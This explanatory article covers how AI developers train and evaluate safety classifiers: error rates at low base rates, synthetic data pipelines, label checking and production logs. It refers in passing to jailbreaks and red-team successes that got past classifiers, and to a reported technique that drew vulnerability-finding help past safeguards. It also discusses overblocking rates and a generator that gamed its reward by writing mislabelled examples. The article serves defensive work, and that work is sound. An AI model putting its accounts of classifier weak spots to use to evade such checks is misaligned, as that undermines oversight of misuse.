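# Training an AI safety classifier on synthetic data, production logs and red-team findings

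## What a safety classifier does and how its errors are counted

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that scores an AI system's traffic for violations of a written policy on harmful content. Each unit of traffic is an exchange, which consists of a user's input and the system's response. Companies that offer large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run classifiers alongside the main model to catch requests for help with weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and other misuse.

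Developers train a safety classifier on labeled examples rather than writing its decision rules by hand. They collect exchanges, label each one harmful or benign according to the policy, and adjust a model until its scores agree with the labels. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several classifiers running at once, each detecting a different kind of harm. What a classifier learns depends on where the examples come from and how accurately people or models label them. Users' habits and attackers' methods change, so developers have to repeat the process, and they train each new version on data that earlier versions helped to select.

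### Inputs, scores and flags

An input classifier reads the user's prompt before the main model answers. An output classifier reads the answer, usually while the main model is still producing it, so that the system can stop it partway. An input classifier can miss a harmful prompt whose purpose becomes clear only in the answer. An output classifier that reads the answer without the prompt can also miss harm, because some answers look harmless on their own.

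An exchange classifier reads a model's input and output together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a test at Anthropic that compared this design with a pair of separate input and output classifiers. Human attackers tried to extract answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the researchers counted an attack as serious if it drew detailed answers to more than five of them. The attackers found 13 serious attacks in 695,000 queries against the separate classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The rate was about half as high with the exchange classifier, but it rests on only two attacks, and the two systems guarded different Claude models.

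The classifier gives each exchange a score, and the system flags exchanges that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold flags more harmful exchanges but also more benign ones, so someone has to decide how many wrong flags to accept for each additional correct one. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. A threshold tuned on one body of traffic can produce a quite different refusal rate on another, and on Anthropic's production traffic the exchange classifier refused 0.038%.

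When the classifier flags an exchange, the system may block the response, send the request to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5, or add instructions that steer the main model towards a safer answer. It may also escalate the exchange to a slower and more accurate check. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage system in which a fast classifier decides whether a conversation touches on biological, chemical or cybersecurity risks, and a second model, which reasons about the policy, decides whether to block. Accounts that accumulate enough warning signs can go to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human. The system may also only record the flag for someone to look at later.

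The harm from a wrong flag depends on what the flag triggers. Blocking a nurse's question leaves the nurse without an answer, which is worse than using some extra computing power on a second check. In the final system that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first stage escalated about 5.5% of traffic. Refusing that much would be intolerable, but the two stages together refused only 0.05%.

### The classifier and the model it guards

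Developers train the main model to refuse harmful requests. A classifier is a separate component that can stop an exchange even when the main model does not refuse. OpenAI trains its model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same input.

Classifiers can block many attacks that the main model misses. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone blocked 14% of them, and adding classifiers raised this to over 95%. Anthropic had filled the test with attacks known to work well on current models, so the 14% is weak evidence of how Claude handled ordinary harmful requests. A developer can also replace a classifier in weeks without retraining the main model.

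### Recall, false positives and precision

Three numbers describe a classifier's errors at a given threshold. They are easy to confuse because each is a share of a different total.

- Recall is the share of harmful exchanges that the classifier flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of benign exchanges that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful.

Suppose a system handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

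| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Benign | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | about 1,090 | about 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 90 divided by 1,090, or about 8%. Eleven flags in every twelve are wrong. In general, if π is the share of traffic that is harmful, R the recall and F the false-positive rate, then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

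When π is tiny, the second term in the denominator dominates. In the example, perfect recall would raise precision to only 9%. To make half the flags correct, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate to 0.009%, or about one in 11,000 benign exchanges.

This is the base-rate problem, and it affects even detectors that look nearly perfect in the laboratory. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, meaning malicious instructions planted in text that an AI system processes. At the same threshold, its best-ranking detector had a precision of 89% when one input in ten was an attack and 7% when one in a thousand was. For this reason *SITO* (2026), which tested a commercial text-safety service on equal-sized sets of harmful and harmless messages, also calculates precision at assumed harm rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. Even 1% is a hundred times the rate of 1 in 10,000 in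 the earlier example.

*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) states that recall and the false-positive rate carry over from one pool of data to another, but precision does not. The arithmetic is right, but in practice the false-positive rate can change too, because it depends on what the benign traffic looks like. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) held the attack rate at 2% and varied the harmless cases. One detector's precision was 11.7% when the harmless cases were all ordinary and 3.9% when they were all chosen to be hard to tell from attacks. Wrong flags also fall unevenly on users, which an average rate would not show. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of an expert meeting called the Columbia Convening, warns that safety classifiers often over-trigger on content related to marginalised groups.

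Tightening the threshold raises precision but lowers recall, sometimes by a lot. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) tested a safety classifier that writes out its reasoning before it decides. Averaged over nine test sets, it caught 76.9% of harmful texts at its default threshold, with a false-positive rate of 15.3%. When the false-positive rate was held to 1%, recall fell to 13.8%. At that same rate, recall was 40.0% for the same kind of classifier without the written reasoning. Even a 1% false-positive rate would produce 10,000 wrong flags in the million-exchange example.

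Some developers deliberately accept many wrong flags. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of requests that the company blocks even though it believes they are probably benign, so that it misses fewer dangerous ones. When the model launched, Anthropic reported that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Low precision may be reasonable if a missed exchange could help someone build a biological weapon. It would be much harder to defend if each flag led automatically to an account ban.

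### Why rare harms are hard to collect and to measure

At the harm rate in the example, a reviewer would have to read 10,000 randomly chosen exchanges, on average, to find one that is harmful, and a million to find 100. Reviewing only flagged exchanges takes far less reading, about twelve exchanges for each harmful one, but it mostly finds the kinds of harm that the classifier already catches. The ten harmful exchanges the classifier missed are among almost a million unflagged ones, a rate of roughly one in 100,000.

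Skipping the review is worse, because a developer who treated every flag in the example as a harmful training example would mislabel about 92% of them. *Prevalence Determines Precision* points out that these errors can't be found from the dataset alone, because the detector would not have accepted them if it could tell them apart from the real cases. Someone has to check the flagged examples against evidence other than the detector's decision.

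Because almost all traffic is benign, the share of all traffic that a classifier flags approximates its false-positive rate (0.109% against 0.1% in the example), so a developer can estimate that rate by counting flags, without labelling anything. Detecting small differences still requires large samples. Anthropic found that its classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, a difference of 19 conversations that was not statistically significant.

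Recall has no such shortcut, since measuring it requires known harmful exchanges. With 100 of them, an estimate of 90% has a margin of error of about six percentage points, and finding those 100 by random sampling would take the million readings already mentioned. Developers therefore choose the cases in their test sets. OpenAI evaluates its misuse monitor on borderline and plausibly high-risk cases from production traffic, conversations from its investigations team, and synthetic examples of behaviour it has not seen in production. Recall on such a set describes performance on the cases someone thought to include, so it is useful for comparing versions but is a much weaker estimate of how much harm gets through in real use.

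### Three sources of training examples

A language model can write as many synthetic exchanges as the developer wants, and the instruction that produces each one also sets its label. Anthropic trained its Constitutional Classifiers largely on such data. Synthetic data can cover harms that no user has yet attempted, in any language and at any ratio of harmful to benign examples. Its weakness is that models prompted to write as users may produce tidier or more explicit prompts than real users do. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that data closer to production traffic could yield better classifiers.

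*Production logs* are stored records of real use. They show how people write, including the odd, half-finished and ambiguous requests that cause false positives. OpenAI's 2022 moderation system used them. But logs contain very few harmful examples, have no reliable labels, and only cover what users of the current system have tried.

Red-team successes are attacks by authorised testers that drew prohibited content past the safeguards. Each one is a proven failure of those safeguards, so it is probably more useful for training than another example the classifier already gets right. But such successes are rare. Cunningham and colleagues recorded one serious success in about 198,000 attempts against their final system. The successes are also unrepresentative, because skilled people trying to beat a particular defence do not write like ordinary users, or even like most malicious ones. A classifier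 trained heavily on these attacks could learn the testers' habits.

### One example from discovery to deployment

Suppose an authorised tester finds a style of request that gets prohibited chemistry instructions past the classifier. A reviewer checks the exchange against the policy and confirms that it is harmful. If the policy is unclear, someone must clarify it first, or two reviewers may label the same text differently.

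A classifier learns little from one example, so the developer asks a language model for variants that apply the same approach to other topics, in other languages and at other lengths. The language model also writes near-boundary benign examples, which are permitted exchanges that resemble the attack in topic or form. Without these, the classifier may learn to flag the style and ignore the content. An engineer also searches the production logs for real exchanges of both kinds and adds them to the labelling queue, where reviewers decide which kind each one is.

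The developer retrains the classifier on most of this material and holds out the rest for testing. Variants of one attack should not appear in both sets, because the classifier could then score well by remembering the attack from training. After retraining, the developer picks a threshold and checks the candidate against the new attack, older attacks and ordinary traffic. The candidate then runs for some time in shadow deployment, scoring live exchanges without acting on them. If its flags look acceptable, it replaces the old version, and from then on the production logs record its mistakes.

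In June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier after Amazon researchers reported a way to get Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic did this even though it judged the finding borderline, since weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. By the end of the month, the new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more benign requests during routine coding and debugging.

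A later round addressed overblocking, since Fable 5 had launched with almost all biology questions blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic rewrote the classifier's policy to allow benign uses, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85%. The announcement is less specific about recall, stating that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content.

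## Generating labelled examples with a language model

A developer who needs a classifier for a new kind of harm usually has a written policy but very few examples of the harm. *Constitutional Classifiers*, published by Anthropic in January 2025, describes a full pipeline for generating examples from such a policy, though it omits some details for security reasons.

### Two lists of categories

Anthropic starts from its constitution, which sorts content into categories in ordinary language. The one for chemical weapons lists as harmful any conversation about acquiring, producing, formulating or delivering the chemicals that international law controls most tightly. It also covers getting around export controls and supplier checks. A second and much longer list sets out what the classifier should let through, and several of its entries echo the harmful ones:

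| Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|
| Acquiring restricted chemicals | Ordering a product on Amazon |
| Purifying restricted chemicals | Purifying natural gas |
| Scaling up production of restricted chemicals | Scaling up agricultural production |
| A recipe for mustard gas | A recipe for mustard |

The mustard example comes from Anthropic's announcement of the research. The harmless list includes everyday or school-level chemistry, such as batteries, baking and cleaning products, and requests with no chemistry in them, such as a workout plan. It also includes requests that are plainly harmful in other ways, such as counterfeiting money or writing a computer virus, which a chemical-weapons classifier should leave to other safeguards.

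Without the harmless list, a classifier is trained only on dangerous chemistry and ordinary chat, and it can separate them by flagging any chemical vocabulary. It would do very well in training but then flag a student's chemistry homework. Including harmless chemistry in the training set makes that shortcut fail. Entries like purifying natural gas probably also keep the classifier from relying on individual words.

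To test the value of the list, Anthropic retrained its classifiers without the synthetic harmless examples, keeping only a fixed pool of ordinary benign text. Including the harmless examples improved robustness to attacks by over 40%. Training on them lowers the scores of innocent chemistry questions, so the developer can lower the threshold and catch more attacks, or leave it where it is and flag fewer innocent users. Anthropic also removed the harmless chemistry, the other harms and the unrelated requests one group at a time. Each removal reduced performance, especially for the output classifier.

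The first prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. A later system covering the same weapons policy refused about 1.74%. Anthropic had greatly expanded the harmless list in between, but it had also changed the thresholds, the training data and the underlying model, so the drop can't be attributed to the list alone.

The later chemical-weapons classifier still mistook some harmless questions about advanced chemistry for harmful ones. It wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and 26% of those in GPQA, which has graduate-level questions. Anthropic attributes these errors to the classifier's limited understanding of chemistry, and larger classifiers generally made fewer of them. The harmless list may also contribute, because little of it goes beyond school level.

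### From categories to a training set

A helpful-only model writes queries for every category, then writes both harmful and harmless answers to each query. A model with ordinary safety training would refuse to write much of this material. Even a helpful-only model sometimes refuses or goes off topic, so Anthropic has another language model filter the results. If a refusal remained in a harmful category, it would keep the label "harmful", and the classifier would learn to treat refusals as harmful.

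The pipeline then creates more examples by translating the existing ones into other languages, paraphrasing them, varying the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives the main model), rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and combining these changes. The meaning should stay the same, so each new example keeps the original's label. This is an easy way to get a lot of text, but variety increases much less than the number of examples. If a developer turns 1,000 queries into 50,000 by using ten languages and five styles, the set still contains only 1,000 different requests.

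Finally, Anthropic adds a pool of benign queries that it collected from contractors rather than from production traffic. The pool gives the classifier some text that was not based on any policy category and is closer to what most users send.

The label on a synthetic answer applies to the whole answer, but an output classifier has to decide while the text is still arriving. Anthropic handles this by training the classifier to predict the final label from every partial version of the answer. For an answer of T tokens (words or pieces of words) with label y, the training loss is

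loss = λ · L(t₁…t_T) + Σ B(y, p(t₁…t_k)), summed over k = 1 to T.

Here p is the classifier's score after the first k tokens, B is a penalty for scores far from the label, and L, weighted by λ, is the ordinary language-modelling loss, which keeps the model from drifting too far from its original training. Under this formula, even the opening words of a harmful answer count as harmful. If the generating model tends to begin its harmful answers in the same way, the classifier could learn to recognise the opening instead of the content.

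The output classifier usually stopped answers before they gave harmful information. When Anthropic cut off its test answers at the point where the classifier would have stopped them, 117 of 10,000 attacks had already produced such information.

Anthropic also found that starting from a model with no safety or helpfulness training worked best. A model that has already learned to treat every mention of explosives as harmful, for example, has to unlearn that before it can apply a policy about chemical weapons only.

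### More data and more variety

Anthropic tested whether generating more examples was worthwhile by measuring recall on machine-written jailbreak attempts at a fixed false-positive rate. Recall rose substantially as the company trained on more of its data. In an experiment that used a quarter of the training text, recall also generally rose as Anthropic used more kinds of transformation. Anthropic reports the amounts of data only in relative terms, so other developers can't tell from them how many examples to generate.

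To test whether the classifier had only learned to recognise the transformations in its training set, Anthropic set aside 5,681 attempts that used transformations absent from training. The output classifier did even better on these than on attempts that used the training transformations. Anthropic offers two explanations other than good generalisation. The new transformations altered the prompts, which are not part of the output classifier's input, and some of them disrupted the main model's answers so much that they looked suspicious.

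Much smaller classifiers can stop improving with fairly little training data. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read the main model's internal activations. The probes were trained on 10 to 590 synthetic conversations to recognise high-stakes situations, replies that could harm someone, or replies that follow the user's instruction. The study scored them by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With 80 examples, the harm probes were within about 0.06 of their score at 590. The instruction probes needed at least 350, and two of the four were still improving at 590.

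These results may be compatible with Anthropic's. A probe has far fewer parameters to train than a language model, and Anthropic tested its classifiers on disguised attacks, where each new disguise probably gives the classifier one more thing to learn.

Checkervarty found that the number of examples depends mostly on how well one kind of conversation prepares the probe for the others. A single kind took only 7 to 11 synthetic examples to reach half of its eventual improvement, whichever concept the probe was learning. But a high-stakes probe trained on one kind scored 0.98 on the others, compared with 0.86 for a harm probe and 0.80 for an instruction probe. If a policy covers K kinds of exchange, and T is the AUROC when a probe trains on one kind and faces the rest, the developer needs roughly

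R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

times as many examples as for one kind alone. With perfect transfer, R is 1. If training on one kind gives no help with the others, T is 0.5 and R equals K. For the harm probes, with four kinds and T at 0.86, R is about 1.8. The estimate is rough (on synthetic data it came within a factor of two in 8 cases out of 13), but the developer can calculate it before seeing any real traffic.

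A model that generates good training data for one concept may generate poor data for another. When the prompts described the kinds of conversation in the test, harm probes trained on 590 examples scored 0.907 with data from DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 0.905 with data from Nemotron-3-Ultra. For instruction-following probes, the scores were 0.932 and 0.710. More data can also make a probe worse. With a general prompt, instruction-following probes trained on data from Llama-3.3-70B peaked at 0.778 with 80 examples and fell to 0.712 with 590.

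### Examples near the boundary

For a chemical-weapons classifier, a question about storing bleach safely is a benign example close to the decision boundary. The classifier learns more from it than from a question about gardening, which it would probably have labelled correctly anyway.

Language models don't reliably produce such examples unless the developer asks for them. For *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for high-stakes and low-stakes conversations, but in the first batch a few telltale words gave away the label too often. They then had GPT-4o come up with situations first and write messages to fit them, and they removed examples in which words such as "minor" or "trivial" revealed the label. The finished probe still rated a message about taking a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes,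 and changed its rating when the researchers deleted "emergency".

One remedy is to pair harmful and harmless examples on the same topic. Most of Checkervarty's harm tests show the same prompt once with a harmful reply and once with a harmless one, so a classifier that reacts only to the topic does no better than chance. Anthropic's pipeline produces similar pairs for training by generating both kinds of answer to each query.

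The closer an example is to the boundary, the more likely its label is to be wrong. Anthropic's prototype also trained on attacks from automated red teaming, in which a model invents new jailbreaks. The company left this data out of its later chemical-weapons classifiers because the supposedly benign examples were too similar to the harmful categories and added noise. It advises other developers to keep such benign queries away from the boundary.

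### BARRED: checking labels by debate

By contrast, Mazza and Levi (2026), in *BARRED*, generate hard cases near the boundary and then check every label. Their method trains a classifier for a custom policy, such as a company's rule that its chatbot must never reveal an employee's GPS coordinates. It needs only the text of the policy and a few unlabelled examples (10 to 30 in their tests).

To make the examples varied, a language model first lists the dimensions along which cases can differ, such as where in a conversation the violation occurs. It then lists many possible values for each dimension, along with how likely each one is. Asking for many values at once yields unusual ones that the model would seldom produce if asked for one example at a time. A program picks a dimension, a value and a label at random, and the model writes a difficult case that fits all three.

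Three copies of the model then debate the label. One is an advocate, which always argues that the intended label is correct. The other two are judges, one lenient and one strict. Each judge gives a verdict, reads the other arguments, and may revise it. If both judges agree with the intended label within two rounds, the example joins the training set. Otherwise, the generating model rewrites the example in response to their objections, and the program discards it after a set number of failed attempts.

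Some of the errors this catches are obvious. For the GPS rule, the model had to write a conversation in which the chatbot discloses no employee's location, but it wrote one in which the chatbot gives the coordinates of three named technicians. Both judges rejected it, and in the rewritten version the chatbot gives the coordinates of service centres instead. Other cases are harder to judge. One rule requires a special reply when a user repeats the same message three times, and the model wrote a user who asks whether adding bets raises the payout, whether adding them lowers it, and whether removing them lowers it. The judges disagreed on whether that was one question or three.

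Mazza and Levi used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini for all of these roles and generated 1,000 examples for each of four tasks. Two tasks were the GPS and repetition rules. The others were checking whether an AI agent's plan follows its instructions and detecting health advice. The table gives accuracy on test cases that people wrote or labelled:

| Classifier | Repetition | GPS privacy | Agent plans | Health advice |
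|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1-nano, prompt only | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, trained with BARRED | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained with BARRED | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompt only | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4.1, prompt only | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, OpenAI's custom-policy model | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

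Training turned GPT-4.1-nano from a nearly useless classifier into a good one on two of the tasks. Its lead over GPT-5-mini, the model that wrote its training data, is large only on health advice. The difference is about 3 cases out of 158 on the repetition task, and there is none on GPS privacy. The practical benefit is mostly that a small model can replace a larger, slower one. All of the models in the table are from 2025 or earlier, so a current model might do better from a prompt alone.

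Mazza and Levi also tested the classifiers on synthetic cases, which they generated separately and had a person verify. The trained GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.99 on synthetic health advice and 0.89 on real health advice. A developer who tested only on synthetic cases would therefore expect an error rate of 1%, when the rate on real cases is about 11%.

When Mazza and Levi trained on the first drafts without checking the labels, accuracy on the human test set fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Having a single model criticise and revise its own examples gave 0.53, which is close to guessing. These results are good evidence for checking labels but weaker evidence for debate. The unchecked version also skipped the rewriting step, and neither alternative used a separate judge without a debate. Because the judges are copies of the model that wrote the examples, they could all make the same mistake about the policy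 and agree on a wrong label.

Accuracy also rose as the generator drew on more dimension values, quickly at first and then slowly. To measure coverage, Mazza and Levi had a language model rate how relevant each value was to each test case, and counted the case as covered if any value scored above 0.5. Coverage rose along with accuracy. Unlike Checkervarty's estimate, this measure requires a test set that already resembles the real cases.

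### Finding labels that do not match the text

Developers without a debate system can look for bad labels in simpler ways, such as asking a second model to label the text without seeing the intended answer and having people read a sample. For the harm and instruction tests, Checkervarty kept only examples on which two automated judgments agreed with the intended label, then had people verify 30–40% of them. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the stakes of each conversation from 1 to 10, then dropped conversations rated 4 to 7 or rated with low confidence. This makes the remaining labels more reliable but removes most of the examples near the boundary.

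Another signal is the training loss, which is high when the classifier's score for an example is far from its label. If the loss stays high after several passes through the data, the label may be wrong. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025), a study from Apple, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues treat all synthetic labels as provisional. To test their cleaning method, they removed the group of examples with the highest loss from existing safety datasets. F1, which combines precision and recall, rose on all four test sets, including from 0.49 to 0.59 on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts. Precision averaged over all thresholds fell slightly on two of the four. Loss is also an ambiguous signal, because hard examples with correct labels produce a high loss too.

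Ilin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a generator, rewarding it for examples that their classifier got wrong. They wanted difficult examples, but the generator learned to write safe text when the prompt called for unsafe text, and unsafe text when it called for safe text. These examples were difficult for the classifier only because their labels were false.

### Synthetic against real data

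A language model can supply the text of a training example, the label, or both. Even when the text is real, machine labels can produce a worse classifier. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) compared classifiers trained on human labels with ones trained on a language model's labels for the same kind of text. The difference was negligible for film reviews, an easy task. On harder tasks, including detecting toxic comments, the classifiers trained on machine labels did worse. They did worst on the rare classes, and for a safety classifier the rare class is usually the harmful one.

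When the text is also synthetic, results on real data can look better than they are. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes only on conversations generated by GPT-4o and tested them on six outside datasets, most of which were real. The average AUROC was above 0.91, but at a 1% false-positive rate the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language-model classifier caught 55%. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, so these figures partly measure agreement with GPT-4o, although the researchers' own labels on a sample mostly matched GPT-4o's.

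In Checkervarty's experiments, probes trained on real examples of a given kind of conversation reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 on that kind. Probes trained on synthetic examples of the same kind levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96, and generating more of the same text did not close the gap. Better prompts helped more than extra examples did. Scores rose by as much as 0.23 when a language model wrote the generation prompts after reading real samples.

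Studies that mix real and generated examples seem to contradict one another. *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (2025) kept the size of the training set fixed and replaced real examples with generated ones. Performance fell steadily on two tasks and three models, and replacing just 10% of the examples was enough to lower it. It fell even when the generated text made the data more diverse, so variety doesn't necessarily help if it takes the data further from real use. But *Augmenting Human-Annotated Training Data with Large Language Model Generation and Distillation* (Borchers, 2025) got the best results in grading students' written answers with a mix of 80% synthetic and 20% human-labelled data. Filtering out inconsistent synthetic examples didn't improve those results.

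Part of the explanation is probably whether the synthetic examples replace real ones or add to them. Replacing some real examples with synthetic ones loses information when a developer has plenty of real examples, but it loses little when the harm appears once in 10,000 exchanges, because the developer has almost no real harmful examples to replace.

Synthetic data gives mixed results even when it is added to existing data. Ilin and colleagues generated 10,000 more examples and used them to further train a classifier that had already learned from three existing datasets. F1 rose by 0.02 to 0.04 on three test sets but fell from 0.69 to 0.57 on ToxicChat. Average precision on ToxicChat rose, however, so the classifier may have become better at ranking prompts while its default threshold became worse. If so, choosing a new threshold on real data would recover much of the loss.

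Pulipaka (2026), in *PSK@EEUCA 2026*, reports that 5% was the ideal share of synthetic data for a classifier of toxic chat in the video game World of Tanks. The average F1 over six classes was 0.597 with no synthetic examples, 0.623 with 5% and 0.585 with 10%. Copying the 5% figure would be a mistake, because the test set contained only three extremist messages and that class counted for a sixth of the score. The classifier caught all three, and missing one would have erased the improvement. A more useful finding is that chat messages a language model wrote from scratch were generic and unlike the short, slangy originals, so Pulipaka had it paraphrase real messages instead.

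Real benign text is plentiful and real harmful text is scarce, so a developer might take the benign examples from users and generate the harmful ones. Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) did this in *Fence* at JPMorgan, for a search engine over financial reports and a chatbot that answers questions about a cash-management product. To make the harmful queries more realistic, they had a second model try to distinguish them from real queries and explain the differences. They used the explanations to improve the generator's prompt and repeated the process.

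The test sets contained only real queries with human labels. For prompt injection, classifiers trained on the refined data had an average F1 over the two classes of 0.92, compared with 0.86 for those trained on data that the generator wrote in a single pass. For off-topic questions, the scores were 0.66 with refined data and 0.45 with single-pass data. The off-topic test set had 200 queries, of which 154 were acceptable, so a classifier that approved everything would have been right 77% of the time. The trained classifier was right 76% of the time, but it caught some of the off-topic questions.

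In this design, every harmful training example is synthetic and every benign one is real, so the classifier can succeed in training by learning to recognise machine-written text. It would then approve harmful queries from real people. The score of 0.92 on real queries shows that this did not happen much with prompt injection, but it could partly explain the poor result on off-topic questions. Anthropic's harmless list protects against this problem by putting machine-written text in both classes.

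Adding a small amount of real data from the setting where the classifier will run can help a lot. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on synthetic conversations, then trained them further on real ones, half high-stakes and half low-stakes. As few as 32 real examples improved the results. Probes trained on both kinds of data also beat probes trained on the real examples alone. This advantage shrank as the number of real examples grew, but it was still present with 256.

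## Choosing examples from production logs

Real exchanges can teach a classifier a lot that synthetic ones don't. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured this in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* for OpenAI's moderation system, which detects content such as hate and self-harm. They trained one classifier on about 90,000 public examples, a second on those plus 69,000 synthetic ones, and a third on all of these plus 60,000 labelled production examples. The table gives each classifier's AUPRC (precision averaged over all levels of recall, where 1 is perfect) on production traffic.

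| Category | Public | Public and synthetic | Public, synthetic and production |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sexual content | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Hate | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Violence | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Harassment | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Self-harm | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.62 |

The comparison slightly understates the value of synthetic data. OpenAI built those 69,000 examples from templates, mainly to stop the classifier from treating any mention of a demographic group as hateful, so the classifier could learn little about self-harm from them. Even so, the production examples made a large difference in every category.

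A company with a popular chatbot can't label all of its traffic, so it has to pick a few thousand exchanges out of millions. Its choice affects both what the classifier learns and whether the company can tell how much harm the classifier misses.

### What a log entry contains

To be useful for training, a log entry needs the text of the exchange, the classifier's scores, the action that followed (such as blocking the answer), and the result of any appeal or human review. Recording the classifier and policy versions also helps, because a decision that was correct under an old policy may be wrong under the current one.

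For an AI agent, which carries out tasks with software tools, the log also needs the tool calls and their results, because the harm may be in a command the agent ran rather than in what it told the user. Each entry should also identify its account and session. In *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, Abdullahi describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which the attackers divided the work among several agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A reviewer who saw those requests one at a time could easily find nothing wrong.

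Some log fields are empty for most of the traffic. In Anthropic's two-stage system, the more accurate classifier scores only the exchanges that the first stage escalates, so a developer who sorted the log by that score would never see an exchange that the first stage had missed. The response is also missing when the system blocks a prompt before the main model answers, so a reviewer has only the prompt to judge.

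The logged verdict can also differ from the action the system took. OpenAI sometimes runs its Safety Reasoner, a model that reasons about the policy, in parallel with the conversation to avoid delays. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, points out that the verdict of such a check may arrive after the user has read the answer. The log then contains a verdict of "harmful" for an exchange that the system delivered in full. A developer who treated only blocked exchanges as harmful would mislabel this one as harmless.

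### What a developer may keep and use

Developers don't automatically have the right to train on the logs they hold. The *Anthropic Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a university centre that studies large AI models, quotes Anthropic as saying that it used data from users who had opted in to train its Claude 4 models, released in 2025. People who opt in are not a random sample of users, and someone planning a fraud seems less likely than most to opt in.

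A company may use conversations for safety investigations under different terms from those for training. Business Today, an Indian magazine, reports that Anthropic may retain flagged conversations for investigation under its data policies. If a company keeps flagged exchanges longer than unflagged ones, its log can become biased, because the harmful exchanges that the classifier failed to flag are among the first the company deletes. The company therefore has to sample unflagged exchanges before their retention period ends, since it can't recover them after discovering a new kind of harm.

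The developer never holds the text of some business customers' conversations. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic opened a public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which looks for misuse across many requests but moves the conversations into storage that the customer controls. Abdullahi reports that Anthropic receives only metadata and cannot use the data for training or human review. The customer's security team reads the flagged transcripts and reports back, so Anthropic can learn that a flag was wrong but can't add the exchange to a training set. More than 100 customers helped develop the system, including a quarter of the Fortune 100, so developers may have few real examples of how large companies use AI to train classifiers on. Synthetic examples could fill some of that gap.

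Some material is illegal to hold. To detect child sexual abuse images, Anthropic compares hashes (short digital fingerprints) of uploaded files with those of known images, so it can recognise these images without keeping a collection of them for training.

Developers can also remove personal details before anyone reads an exchange, as OpenAI did for its moderation system. This protects users but can make labelling harder. If the policy forbids disclosing someone's location, for example, a reviewer can't apply it after a program has masked the address.

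### What flags leave out

Flagged exchanges are the easiest to review, but they give a distorted picture of a classifier's errors. Suppose that 200 of 1,000,000 exchanges are harmful, and that the classifier flags 1,000 exchanges, of which 120 are harmful. It has missed the other 80. Most of these misses have scores just below the threshold:

| Exchanges | Harmful | Benign | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
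| Flagged | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |
| Unflagged, 20,000 highest scores | 60 | 19,940 | 20,000 |
| Other unflagged | 20 | 978,980 | 979,000 |
| Total | 200 | 999,800 | 1,000,000 |

A reviewer who reads all 1,000 flagged exchanges can calculate the precision (12%) but not the recall (60%), because the flagged exchanges don't show how many harmful ones the classifier missed. Retraining on these reviews could teach the classifier to avoid many of its 880 wrong flags, but it would learn nothing from the 80 harmful exchanges it missed. It could get worse at catching them if they resemble the wrong flags.

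Reading unflagged exchanges at random is a slow way to find misses. A sample of 10,000 would contain about one miss on average, and a little under half of such samples would contain none.

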